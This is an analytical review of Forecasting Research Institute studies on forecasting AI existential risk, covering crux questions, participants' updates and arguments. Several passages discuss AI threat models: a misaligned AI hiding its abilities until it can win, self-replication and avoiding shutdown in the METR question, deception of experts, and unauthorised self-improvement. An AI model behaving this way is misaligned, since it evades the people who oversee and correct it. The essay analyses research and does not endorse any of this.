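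The superforecasters rated 13 new questions, and nine of them scored higher than all ten popular ones. The best popular question, on whether researchers would succeed in aligning superhuman AI, scored 0.28%. Questions about AI-made films and language models playing chess scored 0.00% after rounding.

*Conditional trees* reports that, among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times more informative than the popular ones (p = .025). The published scores average 1.22% for the new questions and 0.12% for the popular ones, a ratio of about ten, so by "nine times more" FRI seems to mean ten times as informative. The ratio would still be about 6.5 if the outlier's answer on administrative disempowerment were replaced with the average of the other seven. For later dates, the reported advantage was elevenfold but not statistically significant (p = .10), and the question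 on mass deaths accounts for two-thirds of the new questions' total score.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the interviews. FRI had already screened its 75 questions for informativeness, partly with the same superforecasters who then rated the questions that passed, but it selected the platform questions for popularity. The two questions it drew from the bottom half scored 0.02% and 0.26%, and their average of 0.14% is close to the platform average of 0.12%. Two questions are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that much of the gain may have come from the screening. A fairer test would screen several dozen platform questions with the same one-minute ratings and compare the top-rated questions from each set.

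The evidence that the interviews found new subjects is better. Alignment accounted for 20% of the topic labels FRI gave to its own questions, against 12% for 265 questions from existing platforms, and harms from AI accounted for 20% against 7%. One member of FRI's team also checked 31 alignment ideas from the interviews against the platforms' questions, which fully or mostly covered only two of the ideas and left 17 mostly or wholly uncovered. The gaps were largest for power-seeking AI and for developers' own views of alignment work.

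The process took a lot of work. FRI conducted 24 interviews and had a team write and revise every question. The experts were much keener to suggest events than to rate them afterwards. FRI recommends writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and using language models or paid crowds for some of the work.

### What experts and superforecasters found informative

The experts and superforecasters differed most over alignment. "No aligned AGI" resolves yes if, by 2070, no AI system both passes demanding tests of general ability and shows good signs of alignment, including high scores on alignment tests and the confidence of surveyed experts. The experts in the study gave this question an average score of 14.71%, the highest in the study, while the superforecasters gave it 0.37%.

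The two groups' forecasts also moved in opposite directions. A yes would multiply the experts' forecast of extinction by 1.5 on average and the superforecasters' by 0.8. FRI suggests that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all, which would be reassuring. The experts presumably gave more weight to the possibility that AGI exists and is misaligned. The question combines these two possibilities, so asking about alignment only if AGI exists would show more clearly what each group thinks of the danger.

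Superforecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete harm. In the interviews, 15 of the 21 experts named signs related to alignment and 10 named concrete harms, but 44 of the 75 written questions concerned AI capabilities or investment. FRI concludes that governments may be overvaluing such signals. The scores only partly support this conclusion, because experts rated human–machine parity, a question purely about capability, third, and superforecasters rated growth in deep learning revenue third.

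This study can't show whether the experts and superforecasters differed because of expertise or because of their prior views. Nearly all the experts who rated questions put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, and all the superforecasters put it below 1% in the main survey. Separating the two influences would require skeptical experts and worried superforecasters. With so few raters, none of the differences between individual questions within either group was statistically significant.

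### What the dates imply about the timing of risk

The experts found questions with later dates much more informative. Their questions for 2030 averaged a POM of 0.63%, compared with 5.9% for the later ones (p = .043), and FRI found that the gap remained after removing any single question or respondent. Splitting up the later dates and weighting each published score by its number of raters shows that most of the gap comes from the two questions for 2070.

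| Resolution date | Experts' average POM | Superforecasters' average POM |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 2040 or 2050 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 2070 | 12.7% | 0.5% |

The study's design would tend to produce a rise in the experts' column even if risk peaked early, so the rise is not strong evidence for a late peak. Interviewers asked for signs that grew stronger with each date. More evidence can also accumulate before a later question resolves, and a question that resolved in 2100 on whether humanity had survived would score 100%. Both of the 2070 questions concern alignment or safety, so the subject changed along with the date.

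The screening may also have widened the gap. The experts' stand-ins were moderately good at predicting which later questions the experts would value, but their choices for 2030 correlated strongly and negatively with the experts' ratings. One question that FRI drew from the bottom half, on AI buying goods autonomously, ranked second in the experts' scores for 2030. FRI may therefore have discarded better questions for 2030.

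The dates in the written questions also do not always match the timing interviewees gave. One expert placed AI "cults" with tens of thousands of followers in 2037, but the question asks about 2050. Another placed the failure of deep learning to keep improving in 2032, but the question asks about 2030.

The experts' probabilities are a better guide to when they expected signs of danger to appear. On average they gave a 66% chance that, by 2030, a leading company's AI would behave deceptively in a way that met the resolution criteria, but a yes would multiply their forecast probability of extinction by only 1.1. They expected to see deception early and had already largely allowed for it in that forecast. Forecasters who expect risk to peak early could answer this way because developers might learn to fix such behaviour in time. Those who expect a late peak could give the same answers because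 deception in a weak system doesn't show what a much stronger one would do.

The question most relevant to the dispute about the peak is whether an aligned AGI will exist by 2070. If one does, an early-peak forecaster should think that much of the danger has passed, while a late-peak forecaster may think that the hardest test is still to come. The experts' average figures imply that their forecast of extinction would then fall from about 17% to roughly 10%. The remaining risk could come from later superintelligence, from other AGIs that are not aligned, or from people misusing AI. These averages also hide differences between experts. They would produce a POM of only about 5%, a third of the published average of individual scores, so some experts must have expected to learn far more from the answer than the averages suggest.

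## The adversarial collaboration: design, arguments and change of view

FRI's other 2024 study had people who disagreed about AI risk discuss it directly for eight weeks in April and May 2023. FRI published its report in March 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in December 2025. The study used adversarial collaboration, which Mellers, Yuan and colleagues define in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. When Latham and Erez's findings on goal-setting conflicted, they together designed four experiments that explained the difference. Daniel Kahneman independently developed a similar method about ten years later. Clark (2022) recommends adversarial collaboration because scientists' prior beliefs affect how they judge their own and their peers' research.

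Adversarial collaborations usually produce an experiment. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025), for example, tested three hypotheses about political ideology and rigid belief in two preregistered studies with 6,181 participants in total. No experiment available in 2023 could show whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, so FRI instead asked the two sides to describe each other's views fairly and to look for future evidence that would change their minds.

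*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to test peripheral matters. A question that resolves by 2030 could likewise be peripheral to a disagreement about superintelligence.

### Participants and procedure

FRI recruited 11 skeptics from its 2022 forecasting tournament, where they had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% and had stood out for good reasoning and a collaborative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group had 11 members, all AI safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew AI well. To find them, FRI started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then searched more widely, including at the research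 organisations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. FRI expected everyone in this group to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%, but three started at 10% or lower.

The way FRI selected skeptics probably made changes of mind rarer. It chose them from tournament participants whose forecasts were below 1% even though the tournament had given participants an incentive to share persuasive arguments.

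Participants could spend three to ten paid hours a week on the project. The median skeptic spent 80 hours in total and the median concerned participant 31. FRI asked the skeptics to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* series and other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions with AI risk experts from the AI company DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the British government research agency ARIA. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent programme for the concerned group, so the study is a better test of whether skeptics respond to the case for concern than of whether concerned participants respond to the case for skepticism.

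Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators started threads on points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when exchanges became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then suggest cruxes. FRI moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls.

Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes, and developed four questions for in-depth forecasts of about an hour.

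### What counted as an existential catastrophe

Human extinction counted as an existential catastrophe, and so did "unrecoverable collapse", which FRI defined as either of two conditions that begin before 2100 and last continuously for at least a million years:

- annual world GDP below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars
- a human population below 1 million

This definition excludes some outcomes that people worried about misalignment would call catastrophic. If an AI took permanent control of the world but left two billion people alive in a working economy, the ultimate question would resolve no. One skeptic calculated that even the GDP condition implied the death of at least about 85% of the current population.

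The strict definition explains only part of the gap between the groups. FRI also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%, a ratio of 32 to 1, compared with 250 to 1 for their initial forecasts of existential catastrophe.

### Who changed their forecast, and why

Over the two months, the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In a group of eleven, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, and each median changed only because one person revised their forecast. One skeptic moved from 0.1% to 0.12%, and one concerned participant from 25% to 20%.

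The individual forecasts are more informative. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, five kept them the same and nobody raised one.

| Initial forecast | Final forecast | Participant's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | More weight on an AI takeover without extinction |
| 60% | 30% | Public awareness makes coordination or a slowdown more likely |
| 25% | 20% | People are taking the risk more seriously than expected |
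| 22.9% | 17.5% | The record of *Homo sapiens* causing the extinction of other human species is less bleak than expected |
| 21% | 18% | Regulation, which the participant had not considered before |
| 4% | 2.4% | None given |

These reductions total 55 percentage points. The three participants who cited policy or public reaction account for 38 of those points, and the one who went from 60% to 30% accounts for more than half of the 55. GPT-4 had just become available, and regulators and the public were beginning to respond. Most of the narrowing therefore seems to have come from news the participants would have heard without the study.

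Only one participant in the concerned group clearly credited the study's discussions with changing their forecast. This participant moved from 65% to 55% and now gave about 10% to an AI takeover in which humans do not immediately become extinct. That outcome falls outside FRI's definition, so the lower forecast did not mean the participant thought AI was any safer.

The effect of policy news also raises a doubt about the study's conditional forecasts. Concerned participants often said that adopting a particular policy would barely change their forecasts, yet a few of them changed their forecasts substantially when policymakers began paying attention. These responses seem inconsistent to Rosenberg and colleagues. The responses could be consistent if participants were reacting to a general change in attitudes rather than to any single policy, but then questions about single policies would miss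 much of what changes people's minds.

Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one only corrected a typing error. Discussion had some influence: one skeptic doubled a very low forecast because most other people's were higher. Another, who started at 3%, became more worried after a conversation about instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. This skeptic still finished at 2% after deciding that regulation was likely to make the technology stagnate.

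The skeptic whose forecast rose the most, from 0.4% to 1.1%, had become worried about the transition to AI supremacy, when AI systems would exert growing control over humans before achieving "complete and obvious superiority". This worry is closer to the early-peak view than to the late-peak view, but it is one person's reason for a small change.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that neither group moved substantially towards the other. However, on the measure of disagreement used for their VOD scores, the distance between the two groups' medians fell by about 27%, from 0.628 to 0.461. The researchers expect the METR question to remove about 5% of the disagreement between its median pair. This comparison is rough because the first figure is based on two group medians and the second on two individuals, but it suggests that ordinary events can matter more than the answer to any one well-chosen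 question.

### Persuading experts and newcomers

Few scholars surveyed about their adversarial collaborations had abandoned their original theory, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and about 41% said it was complicated.

Opinions shifted more in about an hour at a public event at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of his book with Yudkowsky, Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, six lowered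 it and 54 gave the same answer. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

People who knew least about the subject were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about it, 60% raised their estimates, compared with 22% of those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. FRI's participants had either worked on AI or read about it for weeks, so the Harvard results give some reason to expect their estimates to change little. But the evidence is weak because the expert group was tiny and people rated their own familiarity.

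The event was also a poor test of whether the arguments should persuade anyone. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates. They interpret the accompanying rise in confidence as a sign that attendees really changed their beliefs, but one-sided persuasion could also raise both estimates and confidence.

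Their question also differed from FRI's. It counted severe disempowerment, had no deadline and was conditional on companies developing AI largely unimpeded. That condition excludes much of the policy response that made FRI's concerned participants less worried. The question did not cover how capable the AI would be, so the answers do not show when the audience thought the risk would peak.

### The main arguments

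Most of the written disagreement in FRI's study was about how soon AI would become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, whether it would have goals that favoured killing everyone, how hard it would remain to do so, and how well society would respond.

On the pace of progress, skeptics thought dangerous AI would need conceptual breakthroughs and advanced robotics, and that society would take a long time to adopt it. Concerned participants thought developers might only need to combine and extend existing methods, and that human-level AI would then speed up further research. They also thought an AI could act in the physical world without robots, by bribing or blackmailing people.

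Participants disagreed about what an AI would probably want. Skeptics argued that the range of possible goals is vast and that few of them require human extinction. Gus, for example, suggested that an AI might be equally happy doing pure mathematics. Concerned participants replied that an AI could be dangerous even if it were indifferent to humans, because almost any ambitious goal would give it a use for resources that people control, and people might try to stop it. Another skeptic expected AI to absorb human values from human data. Stella, from the concerned group, objected that a system can copy human behaviour in training without copying the mental processes behind it, and may then behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

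Skeptics also stressed how widely humans are spread. Claire mentioned Iqaluit, a town of nearly 10,000 people in northern Canada reachable only by air or sea. Ike noted that rural Papua New Guinea has more than seven million people living by subsistence, whose survival alone would keep the population above FRI's one-million threshold. Concerned participants expected a superintelligent AI to find methods that people cannot imagine, or to change the world first so that fewer people lived out of reach.

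Skeptics expected governments and developers to react as harms appeared. James compared humans to an immune system. He also described a "warning paradox", in which his low forecast depended partly on safety researchers being worried enough to work on the problem. Concerned participants answered that regulation usually follows an incident, that efforts to control nuclear weapons and climate change have been inadequate, and that competition rewards less cautious developers.

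Members of the concerned group disagreed about how capable AI would have to be to cause a catastrophe. Vincent thought that an AI still below human level in many areas could wipe out humanity if it could copy itself, act with some independence and find unknown software flaws better than any human. Pascal expected a longer build-up in which the economy would first grow by 15% a year, then by more than 100% a year one to ten years later, and AI would gain the capacity to cause an existential catastrophe one to ten years after that.

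In Pascal's account, the danger comes two to twenty years after transformative growth begins, which fits more easily with the late-peak view. In Vincent's account, it could come much earlier. The group's median of 20% combines both accounts.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end of the project, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the answers largely matched. Concerned participants knew that skeptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Skeptics could explain the other group's worries about rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and careless developers. Blake, a skeptic, imitated the concerned group's tone, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" about instrumental convergence.

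The mismatches concern points close to the centre of the dispute. Skeptics argued that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction, but Rosenberg and colleagues' summary of the concerned group's answers omits this argument. Individual participants did notice it. Quentin, for instance, thought the delay in integrating AI into the economy was the skeptics' most interesting point. Similarly, the summary of the skeptics' answers leaves out the concerned group's claim that survival requires many things to go right.

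FRI's researchers themselves judged how well the summaries matched. A stricter test would ask people to tell unsigned summaries written by their own side from those written by their opponents. FRI did not directly ask participants during the project whether they felt understood, but some later commented that the other group had not understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied.

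The summary of FRI's report calls this "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding and lack of engagement as explanations, while its conclusion calls it "strong evidence". "Moderate" seems right, because people can list someone's arguments without understanding how they lead to that person's forecast.

A call between Blake and Wesley, a member of the concerned group, illustrates the difference. Blake said that current safeguards did not look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley could not see how anyone who believed this could put the risk at one in a thousand. Blake conceded that the two views "may seem inconsistent". The moderator suggested that Blake gave most weight to the many possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake accepted that this might be fair. Wesley asked why nearly all of those possibilities should turn out well for humans, and the call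 ended without an answer.

Wesley had also tried to find out whether Blake thought AI far more capable than humans would be safe, or only that it would not arrive this century. Blake did not rule out either answer. Only the first would be directly relevant to the capability level at which risk peaks. Wesley thought forecasts could not resolve most of their disagreements.

### Different starting points

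Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that many of these disagreements come from worldviews that extend beyond AI. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so they thought it would take exceptional evidence to show that humanity would rapidly go extinct. Concerned participants started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. They thought the claim that humans would survive alongside something much smarter needed exceptional evidence.

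Teshi, from the concerned group, described the two approaches as "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. The choice between them can have a large effect on a forecast. Suppose catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The risk is

0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose survival requires five things to go right, each with a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The risk is

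1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

These invented numbers come close to the two groups' initial medians, even though the second forecaster is more optimistic about each step. Both calculations are valid if the inputs are right. The usual mistake in a default-success calculation is to estimate each step in isolation. Once an AI has escaped human control, for example, the later steps towards catastrophe become more likely. A default-failure calculation can go wrong by treating a safeguard as essential when another could do its job.

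Step-by-step calculation affected some skeptics. One worked through a series of questions from Carlsmith and reached a probability about a hundred times lower than their existing forecast of 0.2%. They lowered the forecast only to 0.1%, partly because the distant future seemed too uncertain to justify the calculated number.

Concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics wanted demonstrations. Kim, a skeptic whose estimate was 0.02%, would raise it to 5% if the METR question resolved yes and the result was "real" rather than a pass on a researcher's toy test. A decisive demonstration might come too late if the late-peak view is right.

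FRI's evidence for the worldview explanation comes mainly from comments participants made while defending their forecasts. FRI also recruited most of one group for its members' forecasting records and the other largely through people who worked on AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues recognise that differences in training, social circles or personality could therefore explain some of the pattern. They noticed, for instance, that skeptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines.

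A worldview can also rest on facts that people can check. The participant who moved from 22.9% to 17.5% did so after finding that the record of *Homo sapiens* with other human species was less bleak than they had thought, not because of any new information about AI.

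## Which events by 2030 participants said would change their forecasts

FRI asked participants with different worldviews about 37 events that might change their forecasts, 33 in ten-minute forecasts and four in hour-long ones. All the questions resolve by 2030 except one on transformative growth, which runs to 2070. Three subjects appeared in both formats, and the answers sometimes differed greatly between them.

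### The highest-ranked questions

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by each group's median VOI. These were the concerned group's top four for 2030, counting the two versions of the METR question once:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of yes | Forecast after a yes | Forecast after a no | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers become less worried | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2.04% |
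| METR question (hour-long version) | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.35% |
| Alignment solution | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 1.51% |

The question about alignment researchers resolves yes if at least three of Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah say that their probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 has halved. The question sets no starting estimates, so a fall from 80% to 40% would count the same as a fall from 2% to 1%.

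The war question resolves yes only if at least two of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia are in an officially declared war with each other for at least a year. The alignment solution is a theoretical one that most people who have thought carefully about the problem agree should work. Experts chosen by the concerned group would decide whether anyone had found it.

The skeptics' list has almost nothing in common with this one. The table below shows their top five and the METR question, which ranked eighth.

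| Event by 2030 | Chance of yes | Forecast after a yes | Forecast after a no | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters become more worried | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Progress in lethal technologies | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |
| AI sways an election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| AI safety body that includes the US and China | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.03% |
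| METR question (hour-long version) | 1% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.90% |

The top question resolves yes if the median superforecaster from FRI's 2022 tournament, surveyed again in 2030, gives AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The median in 2022 was 0.38%, so it would have to rise about thirteenfold. The question on lethal technologies resolves yes if the 20 most accurate superforecasters give a median chance of at least 90% that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100. That technology need not involve AI. The skeptics' interest in this question fits their argument that killing everyone is very hard.

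Among skeptics, the METR question ranks eighth by median VOI but second by median POM, which adjusts for low starting forecasts. This makes it the only question near the top for both groups.

Each figure in these tables is a separate median, so the figures in one row can come from different people. A skeptic who started at 0.1% and gave the group's median answers on the question about superforecasters (a 5% chance of a yes and a forecast of 1% after a yes) would have a POM of about 10.5%, nine times the published median of 1.15%. The published figure comes from Gus, who started at 0.5%. On a question about whether AI would become a partisan issue, the concerned group's median VOI was zero, even though its median forecast was 30% after a yes and 16.9% after a no.

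Some figures also differ between parts of the report. In the main table, a yes to the METR question moves the median skeptic's forecast to 1% and leaves the median concerned participant's at 25%. An appendix gives 0.25% and 30.5%. For the question on AI swaying an election, skeptics in the text put the chance of a yes at 0.4% and their forecast after a yes at 1.5%, while the tables give 0.3% and 1%.

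Each group had only 11 people, so the exact order below the top few questions means little. When FRI resampled the answers, the question about alignment researchers kept its high rank in nearly every sample. The skeptics' question about superforecasters ranked above each of the other questions in about three-quarters of samples, but much of the order below it was noise.

FRI also discarded four people's answers about superforecasters, more than for any other question, because they were inconsistent or implied certainty. The weighted-average rule is easy to break here. For example, a skeptic whose current forecast is 0.1% might see a 5% chance of joining superforecasters at a forecast of 5%, but that alone would require a current forecast of at least 0.25% (5% of 5%).

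### Why each group would follow its own peers

Each group's top question for 2030 is whether people like its own members will change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated such a change as evidence. If people whose reasoning they trust have become much more or less worried by 2030, something important has probably happened. Participants may also have simply been deferring to friends and colleagues, and the study could not separate these two explanations.

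Skeptics trusted alignment researchers less than the concerned group trusted superforecasters. The question about superforecasters had a median POM of 0.43% for the concerned group, while the question about alignment researchers had a median of zero for skeptics. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their forecasts at all. Gus said alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so he saw little reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

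This comparison probably exaggerates the skeptics' distrust. FRI asked what would happen if superforecasters became more worried and alignment researchers became less worried. If a researcher's estimate fell from 20% to 10%, it would still be a hundred times the median skeptic's, so a skeptic could respect the researcher and still learn nothing from the change. A fairer test would also ask skeptics how they would respond if researchers' estimates doubled.

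Peer questions score well because they summarise everything that might persuade a group, but this also means they don't show what persuaded it. The five researchers might halve their estimates because the first very capable systems had proved easy to align, or because AI progress had slowed and superintelligence looked unlikely this century. The first reason would be strong evidence about the early stage of the risk, while the second would mostly be evidence about timing.

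### The question most likely to narrow the gap

The METR question refers to a concrete finding instead. It resolves yes if, by 31 December 2030, METR or a project with similar aims concludes that state-of-the-art AI models can do all of the following:

- devise effective strategies for replicating themselves without direct human help
- acquire the resources they need to operate and replicate
- avoid being deactivated when operating "in the wild", outside a controlled environment

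The tests must take place in real-world conditions or closely simulate them. Evaluators judge effectiveness by their own standards, and if they disagree, a panel of experts tries to establish what most of them believe.

These rules still leave the difficulty of the last ability unclear. One evaluator might pass an AI that restarts a deleted copy of itself on a rented server, while another might also require it to hide from a determined search. Zoe, from the concerned group, thought escaping shutdown would be hard because cloud computers keep so many records of what runs on them. Eve, a skeptic, thought safety organisations would have powerful incentives to conclude that an AI had technically met the criteria.

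Members of the concerned group put the chance of a yes anywhere from 3% to 60%. The skeptics' answers ranged from 0.0001% to 25%, and eight of the 11 skeptics gave 4% or less.

The METR question was the best convergent crux. Its hour-long version was expected to remove more disagreement than any other 2030 question for 33 of the 121 pairs of skeptics and concerned participants, and its ten-minute version ranked first for another 16. The next-best question ranked first for seven. For the median pair, Blake and Yael, the hour-long version was expected to remove about 5% of the disagreement, as the worked VOD example showed.

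Most of that convergence comes from the concerned group becoming less worried if the answer is no. Both groups consider no the more likely answer, and it would lower the median concerned forecast from 25% to 22.8%. It would mean that years of progress had passed without an evaluator finding this set of dangerous abilities. A yes could make the median skeptic ten times as worried, but skeptics think that answer is very unlikely.

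The effect is larger for some pairs. Riley, from the concerned group, puts the chance of a yes at 55% and would lower their forecast from 30% to 23.9% after a no. Flint, a skeptic, puts the chance of a yes at 1% and would stay close to 1.1% either way. The question is expected to remove 23% of their disagreement, because Flint's low estimate brings the pooled chance of a no to about 90%. Riley does not expect their forecasts to converge this way.

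A no is good evidence that AI lacks the abilities if evaluators have run demanding tests on the best models and every model has failed. But the question also resolves no if nobody runs such tests or publishes the results. Ume, a concerned participant, thought people might be unwilling to test a powerful system for these abilities in an open enough environment.

Even a "no" answer based on thorough testing would be weak evidence about when risk peaks. It would suggest that dangerous AI is further away than some people feared, and so that both the first transformative systems and superintelligence will arrive later.

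### What a yes would mean for the concerned group

In their summary of the question, Rosenberg and colleagues write that nearly all participants would become more worried if the answer were yes. But in their detailed results, five people in the concerned group would raise their forecasts by 5 to 20 percentage points, while two would lower theirs, one by 8 points and the other by 57. The table compares those two with Yael and Riley. The first two forecasts in the last column come from the weighted-average rule.

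| Concerned participant | Forecast now | Chance of yes | Forecast after a yes | Forecast after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ume | 60% | 6% | 3% | 63.6% |
| Unnamed | 25% | 40% | 17% | 30.3% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Riley | 30% | 55% | 35% | 23.9% |

For Ume and the unnamed participant, a no would be bad news.

The participants who would become more worried mainly thought that a yes would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Xander, for example, would add 10 points because of the shorter timelines. Zoe would be slightly reassured, because a yes would show that evaluators were good enough to reveal this behaviour by 2030. Others thought that a public finding might prompt governments to act, or that surviving the demonstration would show that people can contain dangerous systems during testing. Riley expected both shorter timelines and a better policy response, and was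 unsure of the net effect.

Ume's much larger change rests on a different argument. An aligned AI able to pass the test could safely show its abilities, but a misaligned one would have good reason to hide them until it could win. It would reveal them before then only if it were capable enough to escape shutdown, too weak to cause a catastrophe and foolish enough to expose itself anyway. Ume thought this combination unlikely, and so would take a successful demonstration mostly as a sign that the AI was aligned.

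This split bears on when misalignment risk peaks. A yes answer would show that AI had gained some dangerous abilities while people could still test it. If developers can use that warning to make later systems safer, the risk from those systems should fall, which favours the early-peak view. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the lessons won't carry over to far more capable AI. If they are right, a yes mainly means there is less time before such AI arrives, and it wouldn't count against the late-peak view.

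However, we cannot infer a participant's view from the direction of their update. Ume is the most reassured by a yes but shares Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that a capable misaligned AI will behave well until it can win. Someone who fears shorter timelines might be thinking of superintelligence, or of the first transformative systems arriving before anyone is ready, and we cannot tell which from FRI's numbers.

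The concerned group's answers to other questions suggest that they worried more about an AI using an ability without permission than about an AI demonstrating one. One question was whether a leading model would demonstrate that it could deceive human experts over a sustained period. The median forecast was 18% if it did and 21.3% if it didn't, so a demonstration would be mildly reassuring. But everyone in the group would become more worried if an AI wrote better AI-writing software without being asked and deployed it without permission. These were ten-minute forecasts, so the pattern is only suggestive.

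A second convergent crux was whether the computing power needed to match the best performance on a leading benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a month. Both groups saw such a fall as a sign that AI could improve itself. Rosenberg and colleagues present this as one of the two best convergent questions because it had the second-highest median VOD. But as a share of each pair's disagreement, its median VOD was only 1.43%, lower than for questions on robotics, war and the shutdown of power-seeking AI.

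### Questions expected to widen the gap

The question about alignment researchers is both the concerned group's top question and the strongest divergent crux, expected to increase the median pair's disagreement by 10.33%. That pair consists of Riley and a skeptic, Claire, whose forecast in the calculation is 0.0000001%, or one in a billion.

Riley sees a 20% chance that the researchers will become much less worried. Riley's forecast would then fall from 30% to 15%, but would otherwise rise to 33.8%. Claire puts the chance at 1% and would keep the same forecast either way. Pooling their estimates gives only a 4.8% chance that the researchers become much less worried, so Riley will probably become more worried while Claire's forecast stays the same. Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected gap of 33.1 points, but averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 32.9, the same kind of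 discrepancy as in the METR example.

The only skeptic whose initial forecast was one in a billion later said it was a typing error and corrected it to one in a million. Using the corrected figure raises the result from 10.3% to about 10.8%, so the question remains strongly divergent.

If alignment researchers became less worried, Riley's and Claire's forecasts would end up much closer together, so hearing from the researchers does not necessarily drive forecasts apart.

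One ten-minute question was whether at least four of 12 AI policies that Muehlhauser had suggested for the United States would be in force by 2030. The concerned group's median forecast was 65% and the skeptics' was 15%. Everyone in the concerned group would be less worried after a yes, while the median skeptic's forecast would not change. Learning the answer was expected to widen the median pair's disagreement by 7.1%.

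The expected widening disappeared when participants thought for longer. When FRI gave them an hour to consider whether the government would formally adopt at least five of the 12 policies, the skeptics' median forecast rose to 50% and the concerned group's fell to 36%. Adopting at least five policies cannot be more likely than adopting at least four, and small differences in wording and deadline hardly explain such a large rise. The skeptics had probably not thought much about the policies in ten minutes, which is a reason to distrust many of the study's other quick forecasts.

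### Unlikely events with large effects

The table gives each group's median answers for several events that participants thought unlikely but that would greatly change at least one group's forecasts. The figures for escalating warning shots come from the hour-long version.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: forecast if it happens | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: forecast if it happens |
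|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating warning shots | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| Hundredfold efficiency gain within a month | 15% | 32% | 2% | 0.30% |
| International pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 3% | 0.09% |
| AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Language model that never describes violence | 10% | 8% | 5% | 0.10% |

Escalating warning shots would alarm skeptics more than any other event in the table. The question resolves yes after two AI-caused disasters. The first must kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second must follow within three years and kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage. Two accidents that did enough damage would qualify even if nobody died, although Rosenberg and colleagues describe these as events in which AI kills large and growing numbers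 of people. A terrorist attack with a weapon that only advanced AI made possible would also count, so the question could resolve yes without any misalignment.

The concerned group changed direction on this question. Its starting median was 25%. Its median forecast if the answer was yes rose to 37% after ten minutes, but was 17% after about an hour. One participant gave 90% and another gave 6%. A disaster might show that AI is out of control, or it might frighten governments into acting while there is still time. As with the METR question, the disagreement depends on whether people can learn from failures in weaker systems.

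For the question in the last row to resolve yes, a language model would have to avoid describing violence whatever anyone typed, while still performing well on a wide range of tasks. There would also have to be robust theoretical reasons to believe that it will never fail. Several concerned participants valued the question because they thought meeting this last requirement would show a much deeper understanding of how such models work.

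A fall in investment or an international pause would reassure both groups. Skeptics often expected AI to become very powerful eventually, so a delay would make them more confident that this would not happen by 2100. In the dispute over the peak, either event would mostly be evidence about timing, not about which level of capability is most dangerous.

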